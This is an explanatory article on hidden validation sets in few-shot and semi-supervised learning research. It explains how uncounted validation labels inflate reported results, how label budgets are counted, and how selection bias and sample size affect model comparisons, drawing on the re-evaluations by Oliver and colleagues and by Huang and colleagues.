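# Hidden validation sets in few-shot and semi-supervised learning research

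## Training, validation and test labels, and how a validation set goes uncounted

A hidden validation set is a set of ground-truth labels (labels taken as correct) that influenced a method's reported result but that researchers did not count among the labels they say the method needs. The omission matters most for methods whose main attraction is that they need few labels. If a paper reports that a method recognises digits well after training on 1,000 labelled images, a reader who has 1,000 labelled images will expect roughly the same result, and may well be disappointed if the researchers used another 7,000 labels to choose the settings.

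*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) drew attention to uncounted validation sets in image classification research. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) found much the same practice in work on language models. A similar criticism of research on training with error-prone labels followed in 2023.

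### What each set of labels does

In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues built the Street View House Numbers (SVHN) dataset from street photographs. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk transcribed the digits, and the researchers resized each digit to 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 1,024 numbers per image in greyscale. A very simple classifier gives each of the ten digits its own weight for each pixel. It computes a total for each digit by adding up the weighted pixels and a constant, then answers with the digit whose total is highest. The weights and constants are its parameters, 10,250 adjustable numbers in all. Training adjusts them in many small updates towards values that give the right answers on a set of labelled images, called the training set.

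The researcher still has to choose how large each nudge should be (the learning rate) and how strongly to pull the weights back towards zero (the weight decay). Settings like these, which the researcher fixes before training, are called hyperparameters. Good values are rarely obvious in advance. For the same network, Oliver and colleagues settled on a learning rate of 0.003 for training on labelled images alone and 0.0003 for one of the methods that also use unlabelled images. The error on the training images is little help in choosing, because a flexible model can memorise those images and still misread new ones. So researchers keep back other labelled images, the validation set, and use them to choose between models or settings, never to fit the parameters.

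Suppose a researcher tries three learning rates and saves four checkpoints, or copies of the classifier, during each run. She scores all twelve candidates on the validation set and keeps the one with the fewest errors. This is model selection, which means choosing hyperparameters, a checkpoint or a whole method by comparing candidates' scores. Early stopping is the part of model selection that keeps the checkpoint from the training step with the best score, whether or not training halts there. Oliver and colleagues use the term more narrowly. They write that they did not use early stopping, since their runs always went the full 500,000 updates, but they report each method's test error at the point of lowest validation error, which is equivalent for the purpose of counting labels.

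Finally, the researcher measures the chosen model on the test set. This set has to be separate because the best of twelve validation scores tends to be partly due to luck.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reduces the convention behind benchmarks to a single split between training data, which researchers may use however they like, and test data, on which they rank the results. Validation labels count as training data under this split, so researchers have had little reason to report them separately. This does little harm in ordinary supervised learning. SVHN, for example, came with 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and 531,131 easier extra digits, and the standard split sets aside 7,325 of the training digits for validation. A researcher who trains on the other 65,932 and forgets to mention the 7,325 understates the number of labels she needed by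 about a tenth.

### Methods that promise to need few labels

Labels can be expensive. Even for labels as simple as house numbers, Netzer and colleagues note that 99% of the image patches their workers looked at contained nothing to transcribe. Oliver and colleagues add that labelling some medical data can involve pain or risk to the patient. Several lines of research try to use fewer labels.

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The aim is to avoid having to label most of the training set.

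In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, the text given to a language model, and the model continues that text with its parameters unchanged. The user should then need no other labelled examples.

Weak supervision trains a model on weak labels, which are error-prone labels from rules, cheap annotators or a less capable model. For example, a rule might mark every customer review containing the word "refund" as negative. The aim is to avoid needing ground-truth labels for the training examples.

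Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a more capable model (the student) on labels from a less capable one (the supervisor). This setup stands in for people supervising systems that outperform them. The student is supposed to learn without ground-truth labels, because those people would not have them.

### How a scarce-label benchmark comes about

Researchers typically test label-saving methods on fully labelled datasets rather than on problems where labels really are scarce. Oliver and colleagues describe how this is usually done in semi-supervised learning: researchers take a standard dataset, discard the labels of most training images, keep those images as unlabelled data, train, and report accuracy on the unmodified test set. For SVHN, many papers keep 1,000 training labels and use the other 64,932 training images without labels.

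This recipe leaves all 7,325 validation labels in place. The set used for tuning ends up more than seven times as large as the labelled training set, whereas in the full dataset it was about a ninth of the size. Oliver and colleagues call this an artefact of how researchers create such datasets, and point out that anyone who had those labels in a real application would train on them.

Some benchmarks are much more lopsided than SVHN. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification*, collected the label counts of several benchmarks and found that the practice was still widespread five years after the 2018 criticism. The counts in the table come from their paper and from that of Oliver and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from those counts. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in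 ten categories, and TissueMNIST contains kidney-cell images in eight.

| Experiment | Training labels | Validation labels | Validation labels per training label | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, usual setting | 1,000 | 7,325 | 7.3 | 8,325 |
| CIFAR-10, usual setting | 4,000 | 5,000 | 1.25 | 9,000 |
| TissueMNIST in the USB benchmark, larger setting | 400 | 23,640 | 59 | 24,040 |
| TissueMNIST in the USB benchmark, smaller setting | 80 | 23,640 | 296 | 23,720 |
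| TissueMNIST as Huang and colleagues set it up | 400 | 400 | 1 | 800 |

Between the two USB rows, the number of training labels falls from 400 to 80, but the total number of labels falls by little more than one per cent.

A validation set can be "hidden" without anyone having concealed it. Oliver and colleagues print the exact split in an appendix. For USB, Huang and colleagues confirmed the figure of 23,640 through a GitHub comment from the benchmark's authors, which suggests that an ordinary reader could easily miss it. In both cases, later papers repeat the number at the head of the results table, which counts only training labels.

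Researchers also have a decent reason to keep the large validation set. To learn whether unlabelled images help at all, they would like to compare every method at its best settings, and a small validation set makes that comparison noisy. *DMT* (2020), a paper on semi-supervised learning, reports that most earlier work on CIFAR-10 used 5,000 validation images. It uses 200, so each image accounts for half a percentage point of validation accuracy. A large set also keeps results comparable with older papers, and Huang and colleagues observe that Oliver and colleagues tuned on the full validation set in most of their experiments for this reason. These reasons seem to justify a large set when the question is which method does better when well tuned, but they don't justify it when readers take "1,000 labels" to be all the labels the result required.

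### Counting the labels

A method's label budget is the total number of ground-truth labels that researchers used to train, tune or design it. For the usual SVHN experiment, the budget is at least 8,325 labels. Test labels count toward the budget only if someone uses the test score to make a choice, because they then serve as validation labels.

Perez and colleagues have a notation that shows where the uncounted labels go. They write the outcome of training as

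$$A(D_{\text{train}}, R)$$

where $D_{\text{train}}$ is the training set, $R$ covers random factors such as the order of the examples, and $A$ is the learning algorithm, including the model's architecture, its hyperparameters and its prompt. A paper that counts labels by looking inside the brackets finds only the training set. The validation labels had their effect earlier, when somebody settled on this $A$ and rejected others.

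On this basis, Perez and colleagues distinguish tuned few-shot learning, in which a few examples train the model but a large validation set is used to choose the settings, from true few-shot learning, in which the same few examples must also be used to choose all the settings. They argue that tuned few-shot learning should not be called "few-shot", and that the fair comparison for it is ordinary supervised learning on all $|D_{\text{train}}| + |D_{\text{val}}|$ training and validation labels. Choosing settings with labels that the method's intended user would not have is oracle selection.

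### The routes by which ground truth enters

Hyperparameter search is the most visible way that validation labels influence a model without being counted. Oliver and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each method through Google's tuning service to find the settings with the lowest error on the standard validation set. For SVHN, this search used 7,325 validation labels, although none of them were used to update the model's parameters.

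The choice of checkpoint is easier to overlook because it happens within a single run and seems routine. ADAPET, a few-shot method for language models, trains for 1,000 updates and keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy from those at 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. A researcher could fix every other setting in advance and still use thousands of labels to choose the checkpoint.

With language models, the wording of the prompt is a setting too. Perez and colleagues recount that GPT-3's developers tried different phrasings and different numbers of examples to improve validation accuracy. CLIP, an OpenAI model, officially needs no labelled examples of the task. It classifies an image by matching it against short written descriptions of the possible categories. But Perez and colleagues noticed in its published code that the developers had tuned those descriptions, and the category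 names in them, on the 1.28 million labelled photographs in ImageNet's training set.

Researchers can also reuse hyperparameters that someone else tuned on validation labels. Virtual adversarial training, a semi-supervised method that Oliver and colleagues tested, shifts each image very slightly and penalises the network if its answer changes. The size of the shift is a hyperparameter, and they found that it had to be 1.0 on SVHN and 6.0 on CIFAR-10. Somebody who copies the 1.0 into a new SVHN experiment doesn't run a search or use a validation set, but the value still depends on a search that used SVHN's validation labels. Perez and colleagues therefore advise against reusing hyperparameters that earlier work tuned on the same benchmark. Settings can also carry over within one paper. *Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Time Series Classification* (2021) tuned its models with 500 training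 labels and reused the settings at 50, 100, 250 and 1,000, so the result at 50 labels depends partly on a search that used ten times as many training labels, plus a validation set.

Decisions about a method's design are the hardest to trace. A researcher might add a loss term (another quantity for training to reduce), check whether it helps, drop it, try another, and eventually publish the version that worked. Perez and colleagues suspect this happened in several few-shot papers that report using no validation set and setting hyperparameters by educated guess. They argue that the algorithms are so elaborate that it is hard to see how anyone arrived at them without validation scores. This is an inference from the methods' complexity, and it doesn't prove that any particular paper used a validation set. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper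 on CLIP, explicitly acknowledges that the developers repeatedly checked performance on full validation sets during development.

Perez and colleagues propose a rule that covers all of these routes. Any example that helped to decide any aspect of learning counts as a validation example, and validation examples count towards the number of examples that the method uses. For a search or a choice of checkpoint, this means adding the number of validation examples to the number of training examples. For inherited settings and design decisions, an exact count may be impossible because published papers seldom list abandoned ideas. The total should then be reported as a lower bound.

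Labels from other tasks are a borderline case. Some researchers choose their algorithm and settings on one or more other datasets before turning to the target dataset. Perez and colleagues call this multi-distribution few-shot learning and say its results are not directly comparable with true few-shot results. However, this approach does not require oracle selection, because a user with few house-number labels may well have plenty of labels for other images and can tune on those first.

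## How labels used only for selection raise a reported score

SVHN's 7,325 validation labels can raise a method's reported accuracy in three ways, even though researchers don't train any parameters on them. First, researchers may use the labels to find a better configuration (a combination of hyperparameters, prompt and checkpoint) than the method's user could find. Second, they may report the winning configuration's score on the same examples they used to select it. Third, they may tune the new method more thoroughly than its baseline, the simpler method it is supposed to beat. Discussions of hidden validation sets often treat these as one problem, although a fresh test set removes only the second source of bias.

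### Oracle selection, optimism and unequal tuning

Oracle selection does pick a model that classifies new examples better, but a user without the labels can't make the same choice. The problem is familiar in domain generalisation, where researchers train a model on some kinds of data and test it on another kind. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) describe choosing the model on a validation set from the test domain, but don't consider this a valid way to benchmark because it requires access to that domain. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that selecting models without the test domain removes most of the gains from domain generalisation methods on Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour is a misleading clue at test time.

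Selection biases the reported score upwards even when all the candidates are equally good. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, compares model selection to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each one shoot once. If enough poor archers take part, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck, and that shot will be a bad guide to how the archer will do in the competition. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, describe the same upward bias, known as the winner's curse, in the observed performance of selected models and medical treatments.

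Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how large this bias can get. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions over 20 generations. Each generation produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed selection set. They then tested the final instruction on 600 separate questions. With 16 selection questions, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. These loops reuse the same questions many times, so a single round of selection should usually inflate the score less.

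Unequal tuning can exaggerate the gap between two methods. The semi-supervised Π-model penalises a network for giving different answers to randomly altered versions of the same image. Its original paper reported that it cut the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 34.85% to 12.36%. When Oliver and colleagues gave the method and its baseline the same number of tuning trials, the error fell only from 20.26% to 16.37%. They also used a different network, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

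Much the same thing has happened with optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 of them and found that fair tuning eliminated most of the apparent advantages over AdamW, the usual choice. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) reversed or evened out earlier rankings just by searching over more hyperparameters.

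A test set that played no part in any choice removes the optimism, because the winner's score on it is an unbiased estimate of its true accuracy. It doesn't remove the advantage of oracle selection, since the better configuration is still better on new examples, and it doesn't correct for a badly tuned baseline. Saying "we never touched the test set" therefore answers only the charge of optimism.

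Once test scores guide a choice, the test set is no longer fresh, and the selected score is again biased upward. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures possible leakage from the test domain as the difference in test accuracy between ordinary and oracle selection. The oracle result is the highest test accuracy among all the settings tried, so the difference includes some of this bias as well as the real gain.

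### The gain from choosing the best of k candidates

We can roughly estimate the increase with a simple model. Suppose a researcher has $k$ candidate configurations whose true accuracies are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. She sees only a selection score for each, equal to its true accuracy plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $v$. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+v^2}$.

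On average, the highest of the $k$ scores is $m(k)$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m(k)$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. Part of the winner's lead is luck. The share that reflects true accuracy is $s^2/(s^2+v^2)$, so the expected gain in true accuracy over picking a candidate at random is

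$$m(k)\sqrt{s^2+v^2}\times\frac{s^2}{s^2+v^2}=m(k)\,\rho\,s,\qquad \rho=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+v^2}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between selection score and true accuracy. The rest of the lead, $m(k)\,v^2/\sqrt{s^2+v^2}$, is optimism. It shrinks as $s$ grows. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows more generally that true differences between candidates can only reduce the bias from selection. Hu and Tang derive the formula for the real gain in a slightly richer form and point out that it is the breeder's equation, which breeders use to predict the result of breeding from the best animals.

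$v$ depends on the number of validation examples, $n$. A model with true accuracy $p$ gets each example either right or wrong, so $v=\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For illustration, the table uses made-up values of $k=16$, $s=2$ percentage points and an accuracy near 80%.

| Validation labels | Random error $v$ (points) | Correlation $\rho$ | Real gain (points) | Optimism (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
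| 200 | 2.8 | 0.58 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

A researcher who selects with 5,000 labels gains about 3.4 points, while a user who selects with 32 gains about 1.0. The 2.4-point difference will show up on any fresh test set. Optimism, by contrast, shrinks as the number of labels grows and almost disappears with 5,000, so reporting the test score instead of the validation score barely changes the result. A large hidden validation set therefore raises the reported result almost entirely through oracle selection.

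These gains are averages, and with 32 labels the winner in this illustration is worse than the average candidate about three times in ten. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) looked for such failures in published data from seven large tuning studies. Among runs in which the search had at some point found a real improvement on the starting configuration, about 10% still ended with a configuration that was worse on test data than the starting one, while about 60% lost nothing to misleading validation scores.

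The formula also estimates the effect of unequal tuning. If a researcher compares two identical methods using 5,000 validation labels, and tries 16 configurations of one and four of the other, the first will score about 1.4 points higher on average. If she tries only one configuration of the other, the lead is 3.4 points. Giving both methods 16 trials closes this gap, but equal trials may not benefit different methods equally, because a method whose accuracy depends heavily on its settings has a larger $s$ and gains more from selection. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) raises this objection to oracle selection and notes that algorithms with more hyperparameters and training tricks have more freedom to fit the test domain.

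The model simplifies in two ways. First, it assumes independent errors, but researchers normally score all candidates on the same examples, and an unusually hard set lowers every score without affecting the ranking much. The model therefore understates how useful small sets are for selection. If any two candidates differ in correctness on 10% of the examples, the gain with 32 labels rises from 1.0 to about 1.6 points, and the gain with 5,000 is about 3.5. Second, the model assumes that true accuracies follow a bell curve, which they needn't. Hu and Tang found that a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, which gave the distribution a long lower tail.

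Even so, the normal model did reasonably well in tests that compared the winner's lead on the selection questions with its lead on separate questions. The tests covered nine settings, with 8 to 256 selection questions. The model's prediction for the ratio of the second lead to the first was off by 0.064 on average. With 16 selection questions, the lead on separate questions ranged from 1% to 51% of the lead on the selection questions.

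Their main experiment also shows that extra selection labels can produce real gains. They held constant the information used to write new instructions, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. On TREC, a question-sorting task, increasing the set from 16 to 256 raised their smallest model's improvement on separate questions from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the extra labels brought no clear benefit, but no version of the procedure gained more than 3.1 points there.

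### Selecting by a biased score

So far the selection score has been right on average. Someone without ground-truth labels might instead select the candidate that agrees most often with weak labels, which can be plentiful. Agreement then differs from true accuracy because of random error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows, and because of mistakes built into the weak labels, which remain.

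Let $r$ be the correlation between a candidate's true accuracy and the agreement rate it would have on unlimited examples, and let $t$ be the spread of those agreement rates. Then

$$\rho=r\times\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+v^2}}.$$

Adding examples brings $v$ towards zero and $\rho$ towards $r$, and the improvement stops at that limit. If $r$ is 0.5, the gain in the illustration cannot exceed about 1.8 points, even with a million weakly labelled examples. About 130 ground-truth labels would give the same gain.

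The correlation could easily be lower than that. A model that copied the "refund" rule exactly would mark "I never needed a refund" as a complaint, but it would agree with every weak label and so score higher than a model that had learned to classify such sentences correctly. If the candidates differ mainly in how faithfully they copy such mistakes, $r$ is negative, and choosing the candidate with the highest score is worse than choosing at random.

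A milder mismatch occurs when researchers have ground-truth labels but select by a different measure from the one they report, such as validation loss (which also depends on the model's confidence) instead of accuracy. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, tested this on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, comparing each selected checkpoint with the one that scored best on the test set. When training ran its full course, selecting by the reported measure often matched or beat selecting by loss. When the reported measure also determined when to stop training, it sometimes did worse.

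### How many labels tell two models apart

Oliver and colleagues approached the question of sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. For $n$ validation examples and a margin $d$, the probability that the measured error rate is within $d$ of the true one is greater than

$$1-2\exp(-2nd^2).$$

By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes $n=\ln(40)/(2\times0.01^2)$, or about 18,400, labeled validation examples. "Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms" describes this as "nearly 20,000" and calls it disheartening, since the semi-supervised methods it compares often differ by a point or less.

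The number is a worst case. Hoeffding's inequality holds for independent values anywhere between 0 and 1, and it takes no account of how accurate the model is. It has to cover a model that is right half the time, whose score is the noisiest possible, and it is loose even for that model. The usual binomial estimate uses the accuracy:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

For a margin of one percentage point, this gives about 9,600 examples at 50% accuracy and 6,100 at 80%. Virtual adversarial training had an error rate of 5.63% on SVHN in Oliver and colleagues' experiments, and at that level about 2,000 examples are enough, which is still twice the usual number of SVHN training labels.

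Selection, however, requires only a comparison between models, not an exact accuracy for each. When two models answer the same questions, those that both get right or both get wrong contribute nothing to the difference in their scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons for this reason, since they increase precision with no drawback. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard error of the difference as the standard deviation of the per-question differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. If exactly one model is right on a share $q$ of the questions, and the true difference in accuracy is $\Delta$, the variance of the per-question differences is $q-\Delta^2$.

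Two models with 80% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would have a $q$ of 32%. Models trained on the same data usually share many mistakes, so $q$ may be much smaller. When $q$ is 10%, it takes about 3,800 examples to estimate a one-point difference to within a point either way. When $q$ is 5%, it takes about 1,900.

Reliable detection needs more. If the true difference is exactly one point and the margin is also one point, the interval will exclude zero only about half the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore includes power in the calculation, meaning the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. The formula for a paired comparison with 80% power is

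$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(q-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}.$$

| Aim | Assumption | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Measure one model's accuracy to within 1 point | Hoeffding's inequality, any accuracy | 18,400 |
| Measure one model's accuracy to within 1 point | Binomial, 80% accuracy | 6,100 |
| Measure a 1-point difference to within 1 point | Paired, $q$ = 10% | 3,800 |
| Detect a 1-point difference with 80% power | Paired, $q$ = 10% | 7,800 |
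| Detect a 5-point difference with 80% power | Paired, $q$ = 10% | 300 |

A researcher needs fewer examples to pick the better of two models than to prove that it is better. With $q$ at 10% and a true difference of one point, she chooses correctly 95% of the time with about 2,700 examples, but only about 57% of the time with 32, barely better than chance. Oliver and colleagues anticipated the argument for pairing and tested it on SVHN, but they still couldn't tell the methods apart using realistically small validation sets. Small sets are useful for detecting large differences, such as those caused by a learning rate that ruins training.

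### Cross-validation on a handful of examples

A user with 32 labels might hope to avoid these problems with cross-validation. With four folds, she divides the examples into four groups of eight, trains on three groups, scores the model on the fourth, and repeats until every group has been used for validation. She averages the four scores for each configuration, chooses the configuration with the best average, and uses it to train a model on all 32 examples.

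Cross-validation is better than setting eight examples aside. In the earlier illustration, selecting with eight validation labels gains about 0.5 points and selecting with 32 gains about 1.0, so cross-validation could roughly double the benefit. The gain can't come close to the 3.4 points available with 5,000 labels, because each average is still based on 32 right or wrong answers. Repeating the procedure with different groupings makes the result depend less on how the examples were split, but it adds no new examples.

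Even 1.0 is probably optimistic. Each cross-validation model learns from 24 examples instead of 32, and the best settings for 24 may not be the best for 32. The training sets also overlap, so the errors in the four scores are related. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the variance of a cross-validation score has no unbiased estimator, so the user can't easily tell how far to trust her ranking. Seldin calls standard cross-validation a heuristic that has no theoretical guarantees but is fairly robust in practice.

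Oliver and colleagues accept that cross-validation can help but doubt that it reduces the noise enough. Perez and colleagues later measured how it performs with language models. The evidence in its favour mostly comes from larger datasets. Schneider and colleagues found that repeated five-fold cross-validation made misleading choices rarer and less harmful than a single held-out set did, but the smallest datasets in their analysis had 500 examples.

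## Semi-supervised image classification

In their 2018 study, Oliver and colleagues mainly tested how much unlabelled images help when every method gets the same network and the same amount of tuning. They used the full validation sets in nearly all of their experiments and tried smaller ones in only one. The drop in reported gains that they found therefore doesn't measure how much hidden validation labels contribute to a result.

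### How the methods learn from unlabelled images

All the methods they tested add a term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$L = L_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{unlabelled}}$$

The loss has a labelled part, which penalises wrong predictions on the labelled images, and an unlabelled part, which needs no labels and is weighted by the hyperparameter $\lambda$.

Consistency regularisation assumes that a small change to an image shouldn't change its category. The Π-Model penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs for two randomly altered versions of an image. Each output is an unstable target for the other because the network keeps changing during training. Mean Teacher gets a steadier target from a second copy of the network, whose parameters are a running average of the first copy's recent parameters. Virtual adversarial training replaces the random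 alterations with an estimate of the tiny change to the pixels that would alter the output most.

Entropy minimisation favours confident predictions. If the network gives category $c$ the probability $p_c$, the extra term is

$$-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

which is zero when one category has all the probability and highest when every category is equally likely. A confident wrong answer lowers this term as much as a confident right one. Entropy minimisation had not produced competitive results on its own, so Oliver and colleagues combined it with virtual adversarial training.

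Pseudo-labelling uses a network's most likely category for an image as the training label when that category's probability is above a threshold. The network may therefore train on its own confident mistakes. In *DMT*, a network trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels misclassified 12.9% of 1,000 other images, and getting the error below 3% required discarding the 60% of images with the least confident predictions.

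Each method has settings that ordinary supervised training doesn't need, such as $\lambda$ or the confidence threshold, so a researcher with a large validation set can gain more from tuning one of these methods than from tuning a simple baseline.

### The 2018 comparison

Oliver and colleagues chose a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a standard image network, because they wanted a design that a practitioner might reasonably pick and that didn't favour any particular semi-supervised method. They ran 1,000 tuning trials for each of five semi-supervised set-ups and for a baseline that saw only the labelled images.

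They went through the best configurations by hand and looked for shared values that worked about as well, because automatic searches can produce settings that differ between methods for no good reason. The final methods differed only in their learning rate, the weight of the unlabelled term and any settings specific to one method. This made the comparison tidier, but the final settings still depended on the full validation sets.

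| Method | Test error on CIFAR-10, 4,000 training labels | Test error on SVHN, 1,000 training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-Model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| Virtual adversarial training with entropy minimisation | 13.13% | 5.35% |

Unlabelled images helped every method on both datasets. The best method cut the baseline's error by about a third on CIFAR-10 and by more than half on SVHN, so the benefit remained under fair tuning. The table doesn't show how well the baseline would do if it trained on all 9,000 CIFAR-10 labels used in the experiment, including those in the validation set, a comparison that Perez and colleagues later asked for.

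### Why the gains came out smaller

The Π-Model's gain on CIFAR-10 fell from 22.5 percentage points in its original paper to 3.9 in the re-run. A gain can shrink because the baseline improves or because the semi-supervised result worsens, and the published error rates can be used to separate the two. All figures in the next table are percentage points calculated from those rates.

| Method and dataset | Gain as first published | Gain in the re-run | Shrinkage from a better baseline | Shrinkage from a worse semi-supervised result |
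|---|---|---|---|---|
| Π-Model, CIFAR-10 | 22.5 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 4.0 |
| Π-Model, SVHN | 14.5 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Mean Teacher, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Mean Teacher, SVHN | 8.4 | 7.2 | −0.5 | 1.7 |

For the Π-Model, the better baseline accounts for roughly three-quarters or more of the shrinkage. The original CIFAR-10 baseline had an error of 34.85%, while the Mean Teacher paper reported 20.66% for supposedly the same network with the same number of labels. The original baseline was probably poorly trained.

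Mean Teacher's published CIFAR-10 baseline, by contrast, was almost as good as the re-run one, so its gain shrank because the method itself did worse in the new network. Oliver and colleagues point out that their network had about half as many parameters as the earlier one, which may be part of the reason. They also cite another early paper on the Π-Model, which reported an improvement from 13.60% to 11.29%. That gain of 2.3 points is smaller than the one in the re-run, so not every published gain was exaggerated.

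The re-run used the full validation sets for both the baseline and the semi-supervised methods, so a smaller validation set can't explain why the gains shrank. Tuning on a validation set of realistic size would probably have reduced the gains further, because the semi-supervised methods have more hyperparameters that could be set badly, but the comparison didn't test this.

Oliver and colleagues also trained a larger network without any unlabelled images, using the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and strong regularisation (measures that discourage memorising the training images). Its average error was 13.4%, close to the best semi-supervised result. They acknowledge that comparing different networks is unfair and present the figure as a guide to the accuracy possible with labelled data alone. They chose this model "after extensive experimentation", so it too presumably relied on well over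 4,000 labels.

*DMT* later nearly matched this result with a 28-layer Wide ResNet, the same size as the one in the 2018 comparison. Its labelled-only baseline had an error of 13.9%, thanks to stronger image alterations and more careful training. The length of training mattered a lot. With an eighth of the labels, the usual number of passes over the data was too few and eight times as many was too many, so the researchers multiplied the usual number by the square root of eight. Their semi-supervised method still cut the error to 5.8%.

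Transfer learning did better on CIFAR-10 than any semi-supervised method in the 2018 comparison. Oliver and colleagues trained their standard network on a shrunken version of ImageNet, then continued training on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, and got an error of 12.09% without any tuning for this experiment. Because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 share many categories, the researchers repeated the test without 252 similar ImageNet categories. The error rose to 12.91%, still slightly below the best semi-supervised result. The same approach gave no convincing results on SVHN, whose house numbers look little like ImageNet's photographs. Transfer learning uses far more labels in total, but the additional labels come from another task and are often free.

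### Ranking methods with small validation sets

To test the effect of validation-set size, Oliver and colleagues took models they had trained with 1,000 SVHN labels and scored each one on ten random subsets of the validation set. They repeated this for several subset sizes from 100 to 1,000 images. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 validation images, as many as there were training labels, but not with 100.

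This isn't surprising given the error rates. A model with an error of 5.6% will make five or six mistakes on 100 images, and chance alone gives its measured error a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The best and worst of the four methods in this experiment differed by only 2.0 points on the test set.

Oliver and colleagues say that the ten subsets of each size didn't overlap, but ten separate subsets of 1,000, the largest size, would require 10,000 images, and the validation set has 7,325. At that size, either some subsets shared images or there were fewer than ten. Shared images would make the scores look steadier than they are, so 1,000 labels may distinguish the methods a little less well than the results suggest.

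Comparing the models in pairs didn't solve the problem. Oliver and colleagues calculated how far each model scored above or below the Π-Model on the same subset, but the error bars on these differences still overlapped at realistic sizes. Pairing probably helped so little because the models made few mistakes. If exactly one of two models is right on 5% of images, the difference in their scores on 100 images has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which is larger than virtual adversarial training's true lead of about 1.6 points over the Π-Model.

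Requiring that error bars not overlap is a demanding criterion, though, and the experiment compared finished models already tuned on 7,325 validation labels. Someone tuning a single method from scratch chooses among much more varied candidates, and 100 labels are plenty to rule out the worst of them. So the experiment supports the claim that small validation sets can't rank good methods with similar accuracies. It doesn't show how much accuracy any of the methods would lose if researchers tuned them on 100 labels, because nobody retuned them.

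### Tuning on a few hundred medical images

Huang and colleagues took up that question in 2023, and their answer was more encouraging. They compared 16 methods on four medical datasets and never used more validation labels than training labels. Besides TissueMNIST, with 400 of each, they used:

- PathMNIST, images of bowel-cancer tissue, with 450 training and 450 validation labels
- TMED-2, ultrasound images of the heart, with 1,660 and 235
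- AIROGS, photographs of the retina for detecting glaucoma, with 600 and 600

Each method had one GPU for a fixed time, between 25 and 100 hours depending on the dataset. The procedure repeatedly drew random hyperparameters and trained a model until time ran out, keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each category, which stops common categories from dominating.

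For every method, the test accuracy of the best model so far rose fairly steadily over those hours. Huang and colleagues conclude that tuning on realistic validation sets can work. The rising curves are weaker evidence than they look, because they start with a barely trained network and would rise for a while even if the choice of hyperparameters made no difference.

Their comparison with borrowed settings is more informative. Instead of tuning, a user could copy hyperparameters from another dataset and train on all of her labels, including those she would have kept for validation. Huang and colleagues tried this on three of the datasets, with hyperparameters from CIFAR-10 and from TissueMNIST. Both approaches used the same number of labels from the new dataset, so the comparison is a fair test of whether validation labels are worth setting aside.

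Tuning beat the settings copied from CIFAR-10 in 24 of 33 cases, with a median advantage of 1.4 points, and those copied from TissueMNIST in 24 of 33, with a median advantage of 2.0 points. However, tuning had more computing time, and without a validation set there was no good way to choose a checkpoint for the copied settings, so hyperparameters may not explain the whole advantage.

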